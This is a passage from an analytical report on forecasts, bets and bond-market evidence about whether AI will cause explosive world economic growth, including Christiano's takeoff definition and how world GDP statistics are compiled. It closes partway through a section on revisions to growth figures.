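| Growth in 2030 | 3.8% | – | 36 | November 2025 |
| GWP in 2047, in 2020 dollars | $348 trillion | $191 trillion to $1,115 trillion | 52 | January 2025 |

RyanBeck's (2022) question, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following...*, is about growth per person, which removes the effect of population growth. It had 73 forecasters in October 2025. Separate Metaculus forecasts of total output and population imply that output per person will grow about 3.8% a year between 2025 and 2030.

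A decade of 6% growth is a much easier target than one year of 30%, yet its median date is only two years earlier. The 43% chance of a four-year doubling before 2050 implies a similar date. Any four-year doubling would also meet the 6% condition, because growth over the decade would average 7.2% even if output did not grow in the other six years. Perhaps the forecasters expect growth either to stay ordinary or to explode, with little in between. That would fit Davidson's simulations, in which growth rises from 8.6% to 33% within three years. But only 36 people produced the forecast for 6% growth, so the similar dates may be a coincidence.

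The forecast for 2047 also has a very long upper tail. The median is $348 trillion, which implies average growth of 5.8% a year if output was $101 trillion in 2025, as Metaculus users expected. The forecast gives a 5.4% chance of more than $100,000 trillion, which would take average growth of 37% a year for 22 years, and a 4.6% chance of less than $50 trillion, about half the 2025 level.

Forecasts on the AGI questions suggest a short boom. The median forecasts are for a 25% jump in output within about three and a half years of AGI, but average growth of only 9.4% five years after AGI. If that average covers the first five years, one year of 25% growth and four of 6% would roughly match it. Forecasters also see a 25% chance that the jump comes more than a year and a half before AGI, which could happen if weaker AI or something else caused it.

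Metaculus users also treat explosive growth and transformative AI as separate events. In February 2026, the median answer from 169 forecasters to *When will we have transformative AI?* (will_aldred and Matthew_Barnett, 2023) was May 2040. In November 2025 it was May 2042, almost 13 years before the median date for a 30% jump in output.

### Where the doubling questions come from

The questions about the order of doublings come from a 2018 essay on AI takeoff by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming influence. Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles in some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to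 days, but people rarely specified when a takeoff starts or ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes Christiano's definition and tests it against history.

Slow takeoff in this sense would still be the fastest growth ever recorded. Christiano expects it because he thinks very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, and will raise growth to perhaps 50% a year on the way to 100%.

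The definition depends on what "before" means. If output never falls, any year in which it doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles. A four-year doubling would therefore finish no later than the first one-year doubling, and nearly every takeoff would count as slow. AI Impacts avoids this by requiring the slower doubling to finish before the faster one begins.

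They then looked for times when the economy doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many years. They found two, both in prehistory or close to it. Between 4000 and 3000 BCE, output doubled in 1,000 years, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. Between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the beginning of agriculture, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of a doubling in the 24,000 years before that. At the growth rate just before this period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

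The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list, so by this standard it was a slow takeoff. The two exceptions may be precedents for a fast takeoff, but they are weak evidence. AI Impacts took the figures from Wikipedia, which relied mostly on estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and the result depends on a handful of guesses about prehistoric output.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises the different problem that AI could improve gradually without affecting GDP until shortly before it becomes transformative. Suppose that AI produces 0.1% of world output and grows smoothly, by the same factor each year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, world output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, world output rises by only 67% in those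 four years, so the takeoff is fast.

The example assumes that AI doesn't make the rest of the economy more productive. If it does, its effects show up in GDP earlier. The post predicts that this help will be small because of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process saves little time if the other parts stay slow. It accepts that a slow takeoff would be likely if this prediction were wrong.

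Metaculus' forecast of 57% for a slow takeoff is also hard to interpret because the question's title doesn't cover the case in which output doubles in neither four years nor one. The question is due to resolve on January 1, 2050. A "yes" requires a four-year doubling, and Metaculus users give that only a 43% chance before 2050. If they thought that no doubling meant "no", they couldn't consistently give "yes" 57%. They may be assuming that the question is void if neither doubling happens. Even people who expect extremely powerful AI can consider this a real possibility. Yudkowsky, for example, expects growth to stay around 5% until AI suddenly kills everyone.

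Christiano himself has put the chance of a one-year doubling without an earlier four-year doubling at about 30%.

### Barnett's markets on Manifold

Matthew Barnett's Manifold question about 30% growth before 2043 is one of a series that differ only in their deadlines. Each market resolves "yes" if world output in any year before the deadline "exceeds 130% of the peak GWP of all preceding years", according to the World Bank, the IMF, the UN "or an alternative highly credible institution". Barnett reserves the right to exclude sources whose figures he does not consider reliable.

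Together, these clauses slightly favour "yes". If three institutions put growth at 28%, 29% and 31%, the market would resolve "yes" unless Barnett excluded the highest figure. He would be making that decision after also betting real money that such growth will happen.

A question can have a stricter resolution rule when its deadline is close. Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025* relies on one publication, the first IMF World Economic Outlook of 2026 to report the final figure for 2025. Barnett's markets need a more flexible rule because nobody can be sure which publication will report growth in 2042.

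The base of comparison confused at least one trader on the Manifold market with a 2035 deadline, who took 9% growth in 2021 as the recent record and asked how anyone could expect more than three times as much. Another replied that growth in 2021 was only about 2.6% when measured from the earlier peak, as the rules require. Much of that year's growth made up for the fall in output in 2020.

Traders gave 30% growth a 3% chance before 2027, 24% before 2035, 36% before 2040 and 45% before 2043. The prices don't all come from the same date, but they are consistent with each other. After 2035, each extra year adds between two and three percentage points. A later deadline gives the event more time to happen, so the gap between the last two prices isn't the "arbitrage opportunity", or chance of riskless profit, that one trader jokingly called it.

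Forecasts of even faster growth are less credible. On *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000% in a single...*, 14 traders in April 2025 gave a 3% chance that output would rise about a hundredfold in one year before 2027, and a 35% chance that it would do so before 2100. Manifold traders gave the same 3% chance to 30% growth before 2027. In July 2025, the 17 traders on *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* gave a 10% chance of a tenfold rise within a decade, which requires average growth of 26% a year.

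### Two contradictions

In autumn 2025, Metaculus had two different forecasts for almost the same event. The first gave a 25% chance that output would pass 130% of its earlier peak by December 2035, with a median date of January 2055. The chance by January 2043 must therefore be at least 25%, and it is about 34% if the next 25 percentage points are spread evenly between those two dates. But on the question about Caplan's bet, Metaculus users gave only about a 15% chance of such a jump by January 2043.

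The wording explains little of this gap. The bet's deadline might exclude growth in 2042, because full figures for that year won't be available on January 1, 2043, but excluding one year would lower the probability by only one or two percentage points. The bet question also resolves by Caplan's public statement, so he could in principle claim victory even if output jumped. But this would explain the drop from 34% to 15% only if he claimed victory in more than half of the cases in which output jumped.

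The forecast of the century's highest growth rate contradicts the forecast for the first question even more sharply. Metaculus' median date for passing the 130% line implies a 50% chance of passing it by January 2055. Passing it requires a year of growth above 30%, so such a year must be at least as likely. Yet in August 2026, Metaculus users gave only a 25% chance that growth would exceed 28.9% in any year before the end of the century. The difference in forecast dates doesn't explain the contradiction, because in November 2025 they gave a 25% chance that growth would exceed 30.1%.

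In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 58% chance that world growth would exceed 21% by 2100. The Metaculus forecast of the highest growth rate implies a lower chance, between 25% and 50%.

### Why the forecasts don't agree

One likely cause is that different people answered each question. Only 43 people forecast the outcome of Caplan's bet, and individual forecasts vary widely. In December 2024, the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus' *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles...* ran from 5% to 50%. With views this far apart, a small group's combined forecast depends heavily on who takes part. It also depends on how a website combines the forecasts. In autumn 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 57% for 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI, while the mean was 51.7%.

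Many forecasts are probably also out of date. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the question about a four-year doubling gained only one forecaster, but its combined forecast rose from 34% to 43%. A few people revising their answers may have been enough to move it. The question about the century's highest growth rate gained one forecaster between November 2025 and August 2026, and its 25th percentile stayed at 7.21%.

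With so few people paying attention, even simple errors can go uncorrected. In October 2025, 13 Metaculus forecasters expected world output to rise from $101 trillion in 2025 to $129 trillion in 2030, or 5% a year. If the IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right, output would have to grow about 6% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach that level. But the forecast on Barnett's question about growth in 2030 is 3.8%.

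Forecasters have little reason to correct such errors, because most of the questions won't resolve for decades. Metaculus schedules the question about the first year above 130% to resolve in January 2201 unless the event happens sooner, so its current forecasters may not live to see their scores.

On Manifold, the long wait for a payout also makes it unattractive to bet against explosive growth. At a market price of 45%, a trader who was certain in July 2025 that it wouldn't happen before 2043 could have paid 55 units of play money for a "no" share and received 100 units in 2043, a return of 3.5% a year. If she instead agreed with the 15% implied by Metaculus' question on the bet, her expected return would have been only 2.5% a year. Traders can earn a far higher annual return in a market that resolves next month. A "yes" buyer might not have to wait until 2043, because the market can resolve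 as soon as an institution reports the jump. This difference may push the price up, which would help explain why Manifold's probability is the highest of the three.

Manifold traders also bet with play money, so they risk nothing they can spend elsewhere. The 2043 market had only 30 traders, and Manifold gives new users 1,000 units for free, so one newcomer could probably move its price.

Polymarket lets traders bet real money on world growth in 2026, but hardly anyone does. Orrery's *Will world GDP growth be 3.0% in 2026?* shows prices from July 2026 that cluster sensibly around 3%, but most of the listed markets had attracted $100 or less in trades. These markets were due to resolve within six months, so a long wait for resolution can't be the only reason for the low interest.

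*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes how the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, scored long-run questions before they resolved. The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers could pay prizes without waiting for 2100, but participants earned them by predicting other people's opinions, whether or not those opinions were right about the economy.

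## What do bets and interest rates imply about explosive growth?

Users of Metaculus and Manifold risk points or play money. A few people have bet their own money on growth, and bond investors have trillions of dollars at stake over the next thirty years, whether or not they think about AI. Both bets and interest rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a bet shows only whether each person thinks the probability is above or below the one implied by the odds, and long-term interest rates would hardly react to a moderate chance of explosive growth.

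### Four bets and their odds

Three of the bets are about the world economy. Matthew Barnett made two of them, one with Caplan and one with Ted Sanders, another sceptic, and Caplan records the terms of both. Holden Karnofsky made the third, also against Caplan. The largest bet is about the United States only, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives its terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet on fast growth against the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

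| Bettors (growth side first) | Stakes | Growth side wins if | Deadline | Judge | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Sanders, 2023 | $1,000 against $4,000, in shares | Real GWP or world energy use passes 130% of its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | None in the terms Caplan quotes | 20% |
| Barnett and Caplan, 2023 | $500 against $2,000, in shares | Real GWP passes 130% of its earlier peak | January 1, 2043 | None named | 20% |
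| Karnofsky and Caplan | $1,000 against $5,000 | Real GWP is at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 | Caplan | 16.7% |
| MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen; Moll and Ho, 2026 | $60,000 against $240,000 | US real GDP per head is at least 15% above its earlier peak | End of 2033 | Official figures, with a neutral arbiter for disputes | 20% |

The break-even probability is the one at which neither side expects to gain. Someone who stakes S to win W breaks even on average when p × W = (1 − p) × S, which gives:

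p = S / (S + W)

Barnett risks $1,000 to win $4,000 from Sanders, so the break-even probability p is 1,000 / 5,000, or 20%. His bet with Caplan also gives 20% (500 / 2,500), as does the 2026 bet (60,000 / 300,000). Karnofsky's bet gives 16.7% (1,000 / 6,000).

If both men want to make money, Barnett thinks his chance of beating Sanders is above the agreed 20% and Sanders thinks it is below, so 20% is neither man's forecast. Their views could be much further apart. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued for the figure in the title. If Sanders also sees a 1% chance of losing the bet, he expects to gain $950 from it. If Barnett agrees with the 45% price on his own Manifold market, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, he expects to gain $1,250.

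Barnett also wins against Sanders if world energy consumption jumps. This condition adds little to his chance of winning if energy use jumps only when output does, but it could matter if data centres used enormous amounts of power before their work raised GDP. In December 2024, the 39 forecasters on Metaculus' question *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* gave a median date of 2082, 27 years later than the median for output. Caplan bet at the same odds without the energy condition, so he got a slightly better deal than Sanders.

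Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones, to slow AI down. He asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits can take a decade. But he loses the bet if output grows by 31%, which requires much less building than doubling does.

Karnofsky's bet is a looser test of explosive growth, because it also pays out if the economy collapses. The 16.7% break-even probability covers both outcomes combined. If Karnofsky considered them equally likely, he could accept the bet if he thought a boom was more than 8.3% likely. He thinks his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

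As Caplan records the terms, Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed either line. That low standard favours Karnofsky, although Caplan has the advantage of being the judge. Caplan has also promised to count production that official statistics leave out, such as goods that autonomous AIs build in outer space. If Caplan dies or can't judge, one of three backup judges still names a winner, but the money is no longer at stake.

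### The clauses of the 2026 bet

MacAskill's side could win the bet without anything close to explosive growth in the world economy. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, US output grows by 15.4% in the year to January 2030, or about 14.8% per head if the population grows by 0.5%. That is very close to the bet's threshold, but world output would grow by only about 6% if other countries grew as usual.

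The bettors use a quarterly series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts. They compare each quarter's GDP per head with the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Using quarters largely avoids the lag in annual totals. An economy that starts to grow at a 16% annual rate meets the condition four quarters later, whichever month the growth began.

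Moll and MacAskill settled the details publicly on X over two days, and each posted a clause that protects his own side. Moll's clause measures growth from the earlier peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. MacAskill's clause counts only humans in the population. Without it, a boom run by billions of AI workers could lower GDP per head if statisticians started to count them as people.

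The BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter and may revise them again years later. If any release shows growth above 15.5%, MacAskill's side wins at once, and no later revision can change the result. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the result depends on the BEA's third estimate for that quarter. Moll's side wins if no quarter has qualified by early 2034, when the BEA first publishes figures for the end of 2033.

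These rules slightly favour MacAskill, who bet on fast growth, over Moll. MacAskill wins if a single release in more than seven years shows fast enough growth, even if the BEA later corrects it downwards. The effect is small, because few errors in GDP are large enough to make ordinary growth look like 15%.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and important, and its author would side with Moll.

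### What distorts the odds

The break-even formula assumes a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. But people who expect explosive growth also expect to be rich if it happens. Suppose Barnett would be twice as rich with explosive growth as without it, and each dollar would then be worth half as much to him. Caplan's $2,000 would be worth only $1,000 to him, so he would need a probability of 500 / 1,500, or 33%, to break even. If he were ten times as rich, he would need 71%.

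The same reasoning applies to Caplan, who would lose his $2,000 in a world where he could easily afford the loss. If he also expected to be twice as rich, he could think explosive growth was 30% likely and still gladly bet against it.

Doubts about payment have a similar effect, but only if payment is less likely after explosive growth than without it. Either man's death cancels the bet between Barnett and Caplan. This doesn't affect the odds if death is equally likely with or without explosive growth, but it does if the AI that causes the boom might also kill the bettors. The parties to the 2026 bet haven't set any money aside and rely on each other's reputations.

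Caplan and Barnett tried to deal with the first problem by tying the stakes to share prices. Caplan explains that $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right, so the loser pays what his stake would be worth if invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in July 2023. If those shares rise fivefold with explosive growth and threefold without it, Barnett risks $1,500 to win $10,000, and the break-even probability falls to 13%, before any adjustment for how rich he would be if he won.

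The other two bets adjust the stakes for consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy but doesn't help if the winner hardly needs it. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 not to him but to a charity of Moll's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The donation's value to MacAskill depends on how much such a charity could still achieve once growth had exploded.

Paul Christiano faced a harder version of the payment problem when he looked for a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano suggested odds based on a 25% chance that real output would grow by more than 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045, which would raise output by at least 46% in total. Both men would have to find the figures believable and agree that automation caused the growth, rather than something like recovery from a pandemic.

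Yudkowsky expects the world to end before AI has much effect on growth. Christiano therefore proposed that Yudkowsky win as soon as the end looked too close for four years of fast growth to happen first. Yudkowsky would collect his winnings shortly before he expected to die, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win in time to spend the money.

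### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices change as soon as investors' expectations do, before any change in growth appears in the statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be very high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise.

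Economists summarise this with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people prefer consumption now to consumption later, and includes the chance that they won't be alive later. σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another in return for a better rate. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Economists' estimates of σ run from about 0.2 to 2, and even at 2, growth of 30% gives a real rate of 16%.

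Expected extinction would also raise interest rates, because people would have less reason to save if they didn't expect to live to spend the money. A very high interest rate would therefore show that investors expected something drastic, but not necessarily growth.

Actual rates are far below these levels. In their original blog post, Chow and colleagues put the American 30-year real rate at 1.6% at the end of 2022. By March 31, 2026, it had risen to 2.75%, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin called that the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He concluded that markets don't confidently expect 30% growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty.

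Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, thinks real interest rates are too low even for a much smaller boom, like the American one that began in the mid-1990s. In that boom, output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years, up from 1.7% before.

### How much can low rates rule out?

The 31% figure assumes everyone is certain of explosive growth. If investors are unsure, a bond's price is an average over the possible futures, so long-term rates respond surprisingly little to the chance of explosive growth. Suppose the real rate is 3% with ordinary growth, but growth may jump to 30% after twenty years and stay there for ten, raising the real rate to 31% for those years. The table shows today's price of a bond that pays $1 in thirty years.

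| Chance of explosive growth | Price today | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41 cents | 3.0% |
| 20% | 34 cents | 3.7% |
| 50% | 22 cents | 5.1% |
| 100% | 4 cents | 11.6% |

A 20% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate by only 0.7 percentage points, less than it actually rose between the end of 2022 and March 2026. Almost all of the bond's value comes from futures with ordinary growth, so assuming faster growth in the explosive futures would barely change the result.

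Shorter-term bonds react more to an early boom. If investors saw a 20% chance that growth would jump to 30% in five years, the ten-year rate would rise from 3% to 4.6%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect an explosion soon, but weak evidence against the odds in the bets or Davidson's central estimate of a 25% chance by 2100.

Chow and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in their post partly because they test higher probabilities. They put Cotra's forecast into a standard growth model and find that real interest rates should be substantially higher than they are. This result is consistent with the table, where a 50% chance adds about two percentage points.

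Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also use interest rates as evidence, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years. But a one-year rate mainly reflects what investors expect over the next year, so it is hardly evidence about 2043. The 30-year rate they also cite, 1.6%, is more relevant.

The argument depends on interest rates tracking growth in practice as well as in theory. Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-protected bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the observations overlap, so they aren't independent. None of these economies grew at anything like 30%, so the evidence can't show how rates would respond to explosive growth.

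Evidence about how extinction risk affects saving is more indirect. The post cites a study from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Extinction risk might affect saving differently, since people may plan for the futures in which they survive, even if those futures seem unlikely.

### How bonds have reacted to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether AI news moves bond yields. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities after these releases, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

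To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured yields around them. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.04 for the 15 trading days on either side of a release. When they widened the window to 30 days, it rose to 0.13, which isn't statistically significant, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

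They then split the releases by how Metaculus' median date for general AI changed. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AI sooner. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and not significant. An earlier version by Andrews and Farboodi, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields, so adding the 2025 models didn't reverse the result.

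In a standard model, the average release lowers either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. If the growth effect lasted, 30 releases would lower expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth in living standards that Americans are used to. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic because AI was improving, so it seems more likely that yields fell for some other reason.

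In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anybody can download and run. Investors may care about who will own the gains from AI as well as how large they will be.

### Why rates might stay low before a boom

Unequal gains could keep interest rates low even if investors expected very fast growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism as a shift of wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold safe bonds expect to consume less, so they want to save more.

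Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that rich investors have more influence on asset prices, and that 30% growth couldn't happen without benefiting the whole economy. Their reply is less convincing if the people who set bond prices don't own the AI.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model with the opposite result. A household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people compete to build wealth before then. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Whether rates rise or fall therefore depends on how people expect to get a share of the gains.

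Uncertainty also pushes rates down. For one common kind of uncertainty, the Ramsey rule becomes:

r = ρ + g / σ − Var / (2σ²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth. People who fear a bad outcome save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. With σ equal to 1, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points lowers the rate by two points. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the large American technology companies' spending on AI implies high expected growth but also great uncertainty. That uncertainty would lower rates, countering the upward effect of high expected growth.

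Treasury bonds may also become safer when AI improves. Faster growth raises tax revenue, which makes the American government more likely to manage its debts, so investors accept a lower yield. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author question the pessimistic reading of falling yields in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Andrews and Farboodi credit Kung and colleagues with this fiscal explanation, which can explain falling yields even if investors don't expect slower growth.

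Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. Having twice as much of everything they already buy would leave people with less use for extra money, but new products could keep them eager to spend. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates might not rise at all if growth came from new products, or if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others.

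The formula also uses consumption, while forecasting questions resolve on output. If much of the extra output in a boom went into chips and factories, GWP growth could pass the 30% threshold years before consumption growth did.

Chow and colleagues point out that if markets are wrong about AI, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that interest rates will rise. They put the potential gain at $1 trillion or more in American government bonds alone. Unlike Barnett, this investor doesn't have to wait until 2043, because the bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds. But if Maresca's 2026 model is right, the investor could be correct about explosive growth and still lose money.

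## Which statistics would settle a question on world growth?

Bond prices can react to expected growth years before it happens, but a forecasting question can't be resolved until a statistic is published. National statisticians estimate each country's GDP in its own currency, and international bodies combine these estimates in different ways to calculate world output. Their latest figures for world growth in 2025 range from 2.9% to 3.5%. That gap is too small to matter today for a question about 30% growth, but it would widen to several percentage points if a boom began in one large country.

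### The main series

The World Bank publishes world growth figures in two places. Its World Development Indicators database covers more than 200 countries and territories and has growth rates back to 1961. The Bank converts each country's inflation-adjusted output to dollars of a single reference year, currently 2015, according to the documentation in Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026). The Bank's twice-yearly *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) instead uses average prices and exchange rates from 2010 to 2019, and also gives a figure at purchasing power parity (PPP).

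The IMF publishes its *World Economic Outlook* every April and October, with shorter updates in January and July. The data begin in 1980. According to the IMF's documentation, the main world growth figure uses PPP weights that change every year. A second series weights countries by their GDP in dollars, averaged over three years.

The UN Statistics Division builds its national accounts database from countries' answers to a questionnaire. It converts output to dollars at the average exchange rate of a base year. It updates the database each December, so its first figures for 2025 are due around the end of 2026.

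Two academic datasets, the Penn World Table and the Maddison Project, value output at PPP. They are better suited to economic history than to settling forecasting questions, because new versions appear only every few years. The 2025 version of the Penn World Table covers 185 countries but ends in 2023. The Maddison Project's latest database covers 169 countries, some over many centuries, but ends in 2022.

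| Series | Country weights | Base year | Latest figure for growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Development Indicators | Market exchange rates | 2015 | 2.9% |
| Global Economic Prospects, headline | Market exchange rates | Average of 2010–19 | 2.9% |
| Global Economic Prospects, PPP | PPP | Average of 2010–19 | 3.5% |
| World Economic Outlook, main | PPP | Differs by country | 3.5% |
| World Economic Outlook, market rates | GDP in dollars over the three preceding years | Differs by country | 2.9% |
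| UN national accounts | Market exchange rates | One for all countries | Not yet published |
| Penn World Table | PPP | 2021 | None |
| Maddison Project | PPP | 2011 | None |

The first figure in the table comes from TrendForce's *Global* (2026), which reproduces the Bank's data. The IMF's 3.5% is from its October 2026 edition, as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and its 2.9% is from the April edition.

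None of these bodies covers the whole world. The IMF leaves out Cuba and North Korea, according to its *World Economic Outlook Database* notes, and the World Bank leaves out Venezuela for lack of reliable data. These economies are too small to change how a growth question resolves.

A larger problem is that Barnett's Manifold rules compare levels of output, but the IMF doesn't publish the world's real GDP in any common currency, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* page. A judge who used IMF data would have to multiply growth rates together. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows that world output fell 2.7% in 2020 and rose 6.7% in 2021. Output in 2021 was therefore 0.973 × 1.067, or 1.038, times its 2019 peak, which is peak-relative growth of 3.8%. The Manifold trader who calculated the same quantity got about 2.6%, presumably from another series or an earlier edition.

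Levels of world GDP are also easy to misread. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters put world GDP in 2025 at $101 trillion on one question and $154 trillion on another, which appears beside Barnett's question about growth in 2030. The year was nearly over, so disagreement about output can't explain such a large gap. The higher figure is probably a PPP total, which gives poorer countries more weight.

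### Market exchange rates and purchasing power parity

Suppose a haircut in Mumbai costs a tenth as much as an identical one in New York. At market exchange rates, the Mumbai haircut adds a tenth as much to world output. At purchasing power parity (PPP), both count the same, because PPP values output in every country at a common set of prices.

Those prices come from the International Comparison Program, a worldwide survey whose results for 2021 came out in May 2024. Between surveys, the IMF updates each country's conversion rate using that country's inflation relative to America's. PPP suits a question about the quantity of goods and services the world produces, and Roodman's long-run data use it. Market rates are easier to observe and better reflect what a country can buy from abroad.

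World growth is currently higher when measured at PPP than at market exchange rates, because PPP gives more weight to countries such as India, which grow faster than rich ones. Over 20 years, growth of 2.9% a year multiplies output by 1.77, while growth of 3.5% nearly doubles it.

In an American boom, the order would reverse. Suppose the United States produces 26% of world output at market rates and 15% at PPP, which is close to its actual shares. If its output grows by 60% in a year and everyone else's grows by 3%, world growth is:

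market rates: 0.26 × 60% + 0.74 × 3% = 17.8%

PPP: 0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 3% = 11.6%

A question with a 15% threshold would resolve "yes" at market rates and "no" at PPP. To raise world growth to 30% on its own, the United States would have to grow by 107% at market rates or 183% at PPP.

Slower American growth would be enough if it lasted, because the United States would make up more of the world economy each year. The table continues the example with 60% American growth every year and no change in relative prices or exchange rates.

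| Year of the boom | World growth, base-year exchange rates | World growth, IMF market-rate method | World growth, PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 23.1% | 19.8% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 24.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 35.4% | 30.2% | 25.7% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 36.4% | 31.9% |

The IMF's market-rate figures lag because their weights partly reflect the years before the boom. Even so, both market-rate series pass 30% in the fourth year, and the PPP series passes it in the fifth. The choice of weights therefore matters less in a long boom than in a short one, unless the question's deadline falls between those two years.

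The difference between the PPP and market-rate series also depends on where the boom happens. China has a larger share of the world economy at PPP than at market rates, so a Chinese boom would raise world growth slightly more in the PPP series.

### Which year's prices?

Real growth also depends on the prices that statisticians use to add up different products. The choice hardly matters when prices change slowly, but it could change how a question resolves if AI made some services extremely cheap.

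For example, suppose AI services make up 5% of a country's output. In one year, their quantity rises a hundredfold and their price falls by 99%, while everything else stays the same. At the old prices, output grows by 495%, from 100 to 595. At the new prices, it grows by about 5%, from 95.05 to 100. The American national accounts use the geometric mean of the two growth ratios, which gives growth of about 150%.

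These numbers are invented and extreme, but they show that "real GDP growth" doesn't have a single true value when relative prices change this much. This complicates Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, which is separate from his bet with Barnett and doesn't rely on official figures. A judge would still have to choose a set of prices to calculate growth.

Official statistics could also miss much of AI's output. The World Bank notes that statisticians often estimate the output of services, including most government services, from labour inputs such as real wages or the number of employees. If a tax office replaced half its staff with AI and did the same work, its measured output could fall. The Bank also warns that measured growth is too low when statisticians overlook improvements in quality. Both problems make questions that rely on published figures less likely to resolve "yes".

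### Revisions to past growth

A data vintage is the version of a statistic published at a given date. In October 2025, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) put world growth in 2023 at 3.5%. By April 2026, more than two years after 2023 ended, the IMF had cut this to 3.3%.

India probably accounts for part of the revision. The IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026) used Indian figures with a new base year from 2022 onwards. The World Bank similarly revised its PPP figure for 2023, from 3.4% in *GEP June 2025 Chapter 1* (2025) to 3.2% a year later.

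Growth estimates for 2025, by contrast, rose. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) projected 3.2%, and the IMF raised its estimate to 3.4% in April 2026 and 3.5% in October. The World Bank raised its headline estimate by 0.2 percentage points, to 2.9%, between January and June 2026, according to The Standard's *World Bank cuts global growth outlook*.

The reported figure for world growth can change even if no country revises its data, because the country weights change too. For instance, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database for April 2006* (2006) lists new PPP weights among its changes.

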